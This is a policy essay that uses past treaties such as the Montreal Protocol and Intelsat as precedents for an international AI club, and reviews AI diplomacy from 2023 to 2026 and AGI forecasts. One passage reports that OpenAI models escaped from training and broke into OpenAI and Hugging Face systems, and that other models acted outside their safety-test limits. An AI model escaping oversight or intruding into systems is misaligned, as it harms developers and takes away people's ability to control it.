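The leaders of the United States, China, India and other large emitters drafted the Copenhagen Accord in 2009. Six countries blocked its adoption, but 141 parties eventually endorsed it, and a year later in Cancún the full conference adopted most of its content in formal decisions. Falkner notes that the accord also prepared the way for the Durban talks, which led to the Paris Agreement. In Paris, governments reaffirmed the accord's goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance.

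Supporters of clubs take this as proof that a few leaders can find a compromise that almost everyone else will accept. Wider approval took only a year, and most of the text stayed in.

Critics answer that most delegations had no part in writing the accord, and that it had no formal standing until a universal conference adopted its content. They credit the UN process with saving a deal that the leaders had mishandled.

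Both readings fit the facts, since a small group drafted the text and a large one made it official. But joining required very little of each country, because each chose its own nonbinding pledge. The accord is good evidence that a club can draft a text for a wider body, but not that outsiders will accept burdensome rules from a club.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened talks in Geneva on ending all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to detect violations. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet government suspected the Americans of wanting to spy.

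The United Nations background paper *Developments since the Fourth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1994) records that the three governments adjourned in January 1962 without a treaty. They continued negotiating in a committee of 18 nations, where the main dispute narrowed to whether a nuclear power should accept three inspections or seven, but they could not settle it. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

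The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both superpowers more eager for a deal on nuclear testing. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev, who had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests less than two years earlier, said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

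After failing for years, the same three governments succeeded in under two weeks because they left out underground tests, which let them avoid the question of inspections. The size of the group had not changed, so it cannot explain their success. An AI club that wanted a verified halt could not avoid inspections in this way.

Having few founders did help the treaty take effect. Only the three founders had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963, 66 days after they signed it. Governments adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of them still have not, including the United States and China, although the 1996 treaty has 179 parties. There have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three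 decades, so a treaty may influence governments before it enters into force.

Any state could join the 1963 test ban treaty, and 122 had done so by 1994. Most gave up little by joining because they had no nuclear weapons to test. The Soviet Union also had a reason to recruit them. An American assessment quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks predicted that Khrushchev would seek as many members as possible to isolate China.

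China and France did not join the treaty. Chinese leaders thought it was aimed at them, and American officials hoped it would put pressure on China's weapons program. China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France stopped its atmospheric tests in the mid-1970s. The treaty may have contributed to both countries' decisions to end atmospheric testing, but it did not stop China from becoming a nuclear power.

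The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three founders and remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United Nations counts about 2,040 nuclear tests by mid-1994, only 579 of them before the treaty. President Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive program of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add that much of the public pressure for a full ban disappeared with the fallout. A partial agreement can therefore last for decades and still make a fuller one harder to reach.

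Countries that joined later could do little about this. Under the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), a third of the parties can call a conference, but an amendment needs a majority that includes all three founders. In January 1991, 100 of the 117 parties met to discuss extending the treaty to underground tests. Most favored the idea, but the conference decided only to let its president keep consulting, by a vote of 74 to 2. The two votes against came from the United States and the United Kingdom, either of which could have vetoed an amendment.

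### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It was only partly the work of a small club. EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer* reports that 24 countries, most of them industrialized, signed it on 16 September 1987. But the US State Department's *Cable State 319737* lists another 31 that took part in the Montreal conference and did not sign at once, including China, Brazil and the Soviet Union, while India sent observers. The protocol also built on a framework convention that governments had adopted in Vienna two and a half years earlier. Its history is therefore better evidence of how a small first membership grows than of how fast a small group negotiates.

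The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its founders had given outsiders a reason to join by limiting trade with them. Brack explains that members had three years to list products containing the restricted chemicals. Members that accepted the list would then have a year to ban imports of those products from countries outside the protocol. A country that exported refrigerators made with CFCs could lose much of its market by staying out. But an outsider that met the protocol's limits and supplied the data to prove it would face no trade restrictions.

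Negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of these rules. Some thought the main aim was to bring in more members, while others wanted to stop CFC producers from moving abroad and considered wider membership a side effect. A note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), recommends such rules for both reasons. They reward countries for joining and make it harder to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing.

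China and India still held back because they feared the cost of replacing CFCs. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the protocol's success to negotiations between rich and poor countries, which produced a fund and guidelines for sharing substitute technologies. According to the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*, members promised aid in 1989, agreed on a way to pay for it in 1990, and opened an interim fund on 1 January 1991.

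We can't easily separate the effects of the aid and the trade limits. The import bans on listed products were not due until about 1993, but a government deciding whether to join in 1990 could already anticipate them.

The protocol became stricter as it grew. In 1990, members agreed on the funding arrangements and on a complete phase-out of CFCs. By 2011 the protocol had 197 parties, which together had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012).

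China and India probably gained more influence by waiting than they would have by signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Their economies were growing, and their future use of CFCs could have undone much of what the founders achieved, so the founders paid for their cooperation.

### The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade

The 23 countries that negotiated the first GATT tariff cuts in 1947 finished in six months. Only ten of them had joined by the middle of 1948, according to *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021). Membership reached about 60 around 1964, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, had about 148 members by 2005. Countries joined because members offered each other lower tariffs. By the mid-1990s, the main outsiders were some Middle Eastern and formerly communist countries and a number of very small states.

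Later entrants generally had to accept tougher conditions than earlier ones. But once they joined, they had a say, because members decided by consensus even though the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allowed majority votes. Under the GATT, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it.

Bearce and colleagues argue that these vetoes made the pact less effective as it grew. They estimated how much more two countries traded when both were members, after accounting for other influences on their trade. In their main model, where *n* is the number of members, the effect of GATT membership on the logarithm of imports is:

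*effect* = 0.33 − 0.06 ln *n*

With ten members, the effect was about 0.18, or roughly 20 percent more trade. With 60 members, it was about half as large and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The GATT finding depends on the method. When Bearce and colleagues used a model that also includes pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT appeared ineffective at every size. The WTO's effect declined with size in both models. Expansion could still have been worthwhile despite a smaller average effect. Ten members form 45 pairs and 60 members form 1,770, so half the benefit per pair could still add up to far more trade in total.

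A club can become nearly universal and still depend on the cooperation of its most powerful founder. In the world trade system, some members' vetoes counted more than others'. The United States and the European Community used their economic power to push the Uruguay Round to a conclusion. The United States later blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which needed three to hear a case. By December 2019, only one was left.

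### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organization that owned and ran communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, presents it as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can match the best humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work.

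The US Congress called for a global satellite system in August 1962. Two years later, the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to create one. American officials had decided almost at once to leave out the United Nations and developing countries. They feared that the Soviet Union would delay UN talks and expected the UN to favor one vote per country. The Europeans briefly considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology.

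The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17 percent, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. The most important decisions needed 12.5 percent on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

In exchange for these favorable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. Those talks opened in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971. Governments began signing it that August, and it took effect in February 1973. It limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes, ended an American company's management of the system after a transition period, and created an assembly in which every country had one vote.

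Newcomers therefore gained real influence, but only after eight and a half years under the interim terms. By then Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite, launched the first one and covered every continent. Forethought argues that the American government cared most about these early choices and was willing to give up later influence to control them.

Many developing countries joined Intelsat because membership gave them satellite service and access to technical information. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It then lost business to regional satellites and fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

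### Why outsiders joined

All five agreements spread, and none collapsed because it started small. The reasons they gave outsiders to join varied.

| Agreement | Benefit that outsiders lacked | Terms of entry | Help with costs | Date for renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Accord | None | Each country chose its own pledge | Promise of climate finance | Review due by 2015 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | None | Same ban for every member | None | None |
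| Montreal Protocol | Unrestricted trade with members | Open to all, with an exemption for outsiders that complied | Fund from 1991 | Regular reviews from 1990 |
| GATT | Lower tariffs | Negotiated case by case, stricter over time | No fund | No fixed date, but repeated rounds |
| Intelsat | Satellite service and technical information | Open to all, with a limit on newcomers' votes until 1973 | Same prices for all users | Talks from 1969 |

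A self-interested government will join if the benefits reserved for members, plus any aid it receives, outweigh the burden of obeying the rules. The agreement's global benefits hardly affect this decision, since the government can free-ride on them. The test ban offered no special benefits, but most countries had to give up almost nothing to join. The Montreal Protocol required expensive changes, so its members had to offer both trade and money.

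Hovi and colleagues ran computer simulations of how this might work for a climate club. Every member had to spend 1 percent of its national income on cutting emissions. A few enthusiastic countries started the club, and the others joined only if they expected to gain more than they spent.

When the founders offered only to cut their emissions further if others joined, the club usually failed to grow. When members received exclusive benefits about as large as the estimated gains from a trade agreement between the United States and the European Union, nearly every group of founders attracted enough members to cover between a third and two-thirds of global emissions. Combining even moderate exclusive benefits with the offer of deeper cuts often raised that share to around 80 percent.

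Paying new members to join also helped the club grow. Either the United States or the European Union could finance a club covering more than half of global emissions for $60–70 billion a year, but membership became universal only under unrealistic assumptions.

The simulations start with founders who already want to act, so they don't show how to persuade two reluctant rivals to found a club. The features that help a club grow can also make it harder to create. Falkner and colleagues find that clubs based only on a shared goal are easy to set up, while clubs with binding rules, benefits and sanctions face the greatest obstacles.

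Founders can partly avoid this problem by adding features in stages. The Montreal Protocol's members created their fund more than three years after the first countries signed, and Intelsat's founders postponed their hardest disputes until 1969.

### What an AI club could offer

**Benefits for members.** A club that built AGI together could share the technology and the profits. Forethought suggests these benefits might be so large that allies would accept a small fraction of them. A club that halted AI development would mainly lower the risk of disaster, which would benefit non-members too, so it would need to offer something for members only, such as a secure supply of AI chips.

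The United States could not offer chips by itself, since it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Handing out chips would also spread the hardware that a halt has to control. Members could instead receive computing time in monitored data centers, much as most Intelsat members received satellite service without building satellites.

**Known terms of entry.** The Montreal Protocol's exemption for outsiders that complied could be useful for AI. A country that did not want to join a club led by the United States might still accept inspections in return for chips. But inspectors would need a reliable way to detect forbidden training runs, which is harder than checking figures on chemical production and trade. The founders also could not promise fixed limits on computing power, because they would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improved. They could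 at least publish the procedure for changing the limits and apply it equally to themselves.

**Help with costs.** A fund could pay for inspections and safety testing in poorer countries, most of which have no frontier developers to restrain. Compensating the leading powers would be much harder. The ozone fund could pay factories to switch to chemicals that did the same job as CFCs. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals would not see weaker AI as a substitute, and might not accept any amount of money instead.

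**A date for renegotiation.** Intelsat's founders all expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had good reason to take control early and promise to share it later, and the Europeans had good reason to wait. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a deal if its dominance in AI grows over time. The United States might also be less willing to keep its promise when the date for renegotiation arrives.

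Short timelines make a fixed date for renegotiation a problem. If AGI arrived in five years, an AI club that followed Intelsat's schedule would adopt its permanent terms more than three years after AGI. The founders could instead tie renegotiation to capabilities, for example by requiring a wider group's approval before anyone trained a model above a certain level. Newcomers would then have a say before the most important decision, but the founders would have to hold part of the universal negotiation they had hoped to postpone.

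### Whether newcomers would have a say

Forethought's paper suggests two levels of membership, with full access to the technology for a few founders and limited access for countries that join later. A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, would avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but would also give the project a monopoly on developing AGI. Countries that joined after the project succeeded might be unable to undo that monopoly, whatever votes they received.

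Countries that stay out of an AGI project could also cause it more trouble than outsiders caused Intelsat. Intersputnik was harmless partly because the Soviet Union lagged in satellite technology and had little need for an international system. China already has advanced AI developers, so a project among American allies could face a serious competitor. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce both racing and the risk of war, though it expects a small group of allies to be more feasible.

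The older agreements suggest that newcomers gain influence when the founders still need something from them. The founders of the Montreal Protocol needed China and India to limit their use of CFCs, and Intelsat needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. By 1991 the United States and the United Kingdom needed very little from the other members of the test ban treaty, so they could ignore a large majority.

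The Netherlands and Taiwan are in a strong position to bargain over AI because a club's founders would depend on their chip industries. Most countries have nothing comparable, but a club that wanted to enforce a worldwide halt would need inspectors in many of them. Those countries could demand votes in the club in return for access. They would have to do so before letting the inspectors in, and they would get better terms if they negotiated as a bloc, as the Europeans did with Intelsat.

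## What AI talks of different sizes have produced since 2023

Trade, ozone and satellite agreements can only suggest how AI talks will go. Since 2023, governments have also negotiated about AI itself, in groups ranging from two states to all 193 members of the United Nations. The table compares eight texts and measures the time from the month governments publicly began each process to the month they adopted or announced the result. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, so that text is an earlier benchmark for universal talks.

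| Text | States | Launch to text | Legally binding | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | 2 | 4 months | No | Both |
| G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 | 7, plus the EU | 5 months | No | United States only |
| Pax Silica declaration, 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Signed at launch | No | United States only |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, plus the EU | 5 months | No | Both |
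| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 | 12 months | Agreement to found a body | China only |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 57, plus the EU | About 2 years | Yes, for parties that ratify | United States only |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 193 | 11 months | No | Both |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 | 24 months | No | China only |

None of the texts that both the United States and China have agreed to limits what either country may build. Larger groups tended to take longer, but the UN's members needed 11 months to create two new bodies, while 29 countries needed 12 months to agree to found one.

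The intervals are rough, partly because governments often talk before they announce anything. They also depend on meeting schedules. UNESCO's General Conference, which normally meets every two years, ordered the recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it at its next regular session, in November 2021.

### What the United States and China wrote down

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks. These would be the first AI talks between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by Stanford University's DigiChina project, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

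Incidents involving AI models over the summer gave both governments a reason to talk. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that a large group of OpenAI models escaped from training in July, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot later acted outside the limits of their safety tests. The essay still advised low expectations for the September summit because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models.

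Officials discussed AI the weekend before that summit, during wider trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts each government published afterward, which match closely. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange by or in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

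In its account, the White House used "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese account uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows that the governments did not publish a single agreed text.

Neither account explains how the channel would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if its country's models were involved in a serious incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel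 or what would happen after an alert.

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents had a similar purpose. After Chernobyl, 62 states agreed in 25 days on who must give warning, when, and what information to send. The United States and China had four months for two-party talks but have published none of those details. They may have settled some in private, and Chernobyl did far more harm than any AI incident of 2026. Still, the smaller group did not produce a more specific public commitment.

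There is even less written record of what the leaders discussed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

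Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as calling this "very important." But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

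In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden reached a narrower agreement that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. The White House included it in its written account of their meeting, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites it. Bessent's version would cover every military decision, but it is less well recorded, so a future American or Chinese government could deny that anyone had ever agreed to it.

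A supporter of clubs can point out that two rivals created a dialogue and an incident channel within four months, while their companies were racing each other. This supports the claim that two states can quickly agree to talk, but there is much less evidence that they can quickly agree on limits. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Washington tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

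### Groups of seven to fifty-seven

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process on AI. By the end of October they had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Supporters of like-minded clubs would expect roughly this result, since governments with similar views finished quickly and made modest requests of companies.

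Political attention later faded. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials updated the process's reporting framework in May 2026, but that the texts leaders adopted at their June summit in Évian, France, did not mention the process. The leaders issued nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The omission doesn't end the process, and companies can still file reports, but a voluntary code depends heavily on leaders continuing to care whether anyone follows it.

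Britain brought together a larger and more mixed group at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that the summit "beat the odds" and credited it with pushing for scientists to assess AI risks regularly. At a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

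The only treaty in the table came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states. Its members negotiated the text with 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and adopted it in May 2024 after about two years. The treaty commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

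The Council of Europe convention's exceptions matter as much as its binding form. Its parties do not have to apply it to national security and can choose how to deal with private companies. An agreement on frontier AI would have to cover private companies above all, and governments increasingly treat their best models as a matter of national security. As with the 1992 climate convention, broad wording made it easier for reluctant governments to sign.

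The United States and China have gathered separate groups of partners. The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on securing supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit in Washington. The new partners included the Netherlands, and Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica therefore has the support of the home countries of ASML and TSMC, whose help the United States would need to offer chips to members of an AI club.

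Pax Silica has grown quickly partly because partners get a role in the supply chain and a chance at American money without having to restrict their own AI. One planned pilot would speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement endorsing a pro-growth approach to AI.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Asia Times (2026) reported partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South. The two counts may differ only in whether they include China. Chinese officials present the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Its headquarters would tentatively be in Shanghai.

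Critics of clubs predicted that outsiders would form rival groups, and Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards. Pax Silica and China's organization fit that pattern fairly well, but neither the United States nor China formed its group in response to an attempt by the other to halt AI. They were competing over supplies, markets and influence, and would probably have gathered partners even if no one had proposed a club for AI safety.

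### What the United Nations has produced

UNESCO's 193 members, including China, adopted a recommendation on AI by consensus in 2021. The United States had left the agency and did not return until 2023. The recommendation covers subjects such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, but it is not legally binding. It shows that a universal body can produce a detailed text on AI in two years when no one has to give up much.

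UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, promising a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI governance. The General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments and could have blocked them if the rules had required consensus.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. This strongly supports the premise that a few states control most frontier AI. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize its evidence. The European Union welcomed the panel as a factual baseline for governments, so it may help negotiators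 even though it has no power over them.

The report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members had a seat, and delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the European Union's statement to the meeting, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola said that success would mean greater clarity about AI's opportunities and challenges, and a willingness to keep working together. A meeting could succeed by that standard without deciding anything.

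The output was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It describes areas of emerging agreement, such as the need to protect children and to help poorer countries build their own AI. Co-chairs can write a summary without negotiating every sentence, which avoids the delays of a consensus rule. But such a summary can't show what governments would agree to sign.

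Governments and other groups disagreed about the meeting's purpose while it was being prepared. During six months of consultations, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. A worldwide AI treaty negotiated by these governments would therefore probably begin with access and training, as many poorer countries want, and leave limits on frontier models for later.

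The United States took part at a working level, and its speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth. Some participants at a later discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues' forum saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI rules, while others found the discussion abstract. Chan and Alden, with the UN's new mechanisms in mind, similarly list hollowness as one of the two main risks for global AI governance.

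The next session is due in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first in Geneva. The panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents at the time of the New York session would handle tasks about three to six times as long as they could at the time of the Geneva session. The UN has so far authorized no sessions after New York, although the scientific panel has a three-year term.

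### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to seek a global AI deal through the G20, which is larger than the G7 and much smaller than the UN. Its members include the United States, China and most other large economies, and Britain will lead it in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Burnham gave more detail about the plan on 30 November.

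As Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
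- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Britain would then try to win agreement on them during its G20 presidency. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government has put this ahead of a domestic AI law. Burnham's ministers may also need time to agree among themselves. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

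China and the United States could probably both accept parts of the Compact in general terms. Xi already calls for human control, and the channel agreed in September gives them a start on reporting incidents. Independent checks would be harder for them to accept, since China is unlikely to open its training processes to outsiders and Trump opposes regulation that might slow American companies. At L'Aquila in 2009, the major economies accepted a limit on warming but not a target that implied cuts for particular countries. The Compact could similarly attract signatures until Britain turns its principles into binding standards.

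British officials have a more encouraging precedent in the G20 summit that Gordon Brown hosted in London in April 2009, where leaders agreed on measures to contain the financial crisis. All 17 members of the forum that met at L'Aquila three months later also belonged to the G20. Largely the same leaders, in groups of about the same size, agreed on finance and then stalled on climate. They all feared a collapse of the banking system, but they disagreed about who should pay for emission cuts.

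It is unclear whether Britain would go ahead without the United States or China. Burnham's announcement contains no fallback if either refuses. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, holds that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both countries on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, uses the phrase "coalition of the willing" in its headline, which suggests starting with whoever agrees. But under the plan it describes, Britain would still try to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions, on a very tight schedule.

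The G20 usually decides by consensus, but an American refusal would not necessarily stop the other members from adopting a text. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa (Rogers, *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, 2026), and the other members adopted a declaration anyway. Britain could also turn to countries with less power over AI, an approach that Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) favors.

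Based on the UN panel's figures, the Compact without the United States could cover at most about 25 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, even if every other country joined. Without China as well, the share would fall to about 10 percent. Such a group could still develop safety tests and share incident reports, and it might write standards that American companies choose to follow, but it could not stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China.

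### Size or shared interests

Group size predicts speed moderately well. Groups of up to 28 states finished in four or five months, except Pax Silica, whose members signed their declaration at its launch. The two slowest texts came from the Council of Europe's group of 57 and the UN's 193. But the Council of Europe's group was also the only one writing a binding treaty, which would have taken longer at any size. The 2025 UN resolution took less than half as long as that treaty.

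How far the parties' interests agree predicts the content of a deal better than the number of parties does. The clearest evidence comes from groups whose size stayed about the same while their results changed. The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and left it out of its leaders' texts in 2026. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley but refused to sign the one in Paris. Earlier talks on AI between American and Chinese officials produced little, but after a summer of incidents the two sides agreed on a channel.

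Groups of very different sizes have also reached similar agreements. In the summer of 2026, Pax Silica worked on supplies, China's organization on innovation, and governments at the UN on building capacity. Even the European Union, which has the strictest AI law, postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Most governments wanted more AI, and their agreements reflected that whether 24, 29 or 193 of them were invited.

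One comparison favors small groups. In July 2026 the Trump administration sent a working-level official to Geneva to talk about growth, and in September the president himself agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents. The administration and its general attitude to regulation had not changed between the two meetings. A private meeting between two leaders may therefore get a reluctant power to do something it would not do in front of 163 delegations. That would make a club of two a useful place to begin, although a dialogue does not itself place limits on AI.

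Eight texts are too few to measure either effect, and they are not independent. The United States took part in most of the talks, so its change of government in January 2025 accounts for several of the differences. Governments also chose small groups for some tasks and large ones for others. Most importantly, no forum of any size that includes both leading powers has yet tried to write binding limits on frontier AI, so the record can't show that two states would succeed at that task or that 193 would fail.

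## How much time there is, and when it should decide the choice

The time governments have left to agree on limits for frontier AI depends partly on when AI will overtake human experts. Two prominent forecasts of that date are more than twenty years apart.

### What the forecasts measure

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published the earlier forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

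Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive of the group's models, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI research this much by November. The group changed its forecast mainly because of a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

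METR guessed that AI itself now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that guess was. It also concluded that faster growth in training hardware could not explain the change. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate that changed the forecast.

The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. But the forecasts they made in the summer of 2026 now look too slow.

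The later forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports when experts polled in April and May 2026 expected most of their panel to agree that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The AI must also be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

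The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

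Some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company years before anyone sold AI that could do every office job. But AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would probably meet the panel's definition soon after it became cheap enough to sell, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

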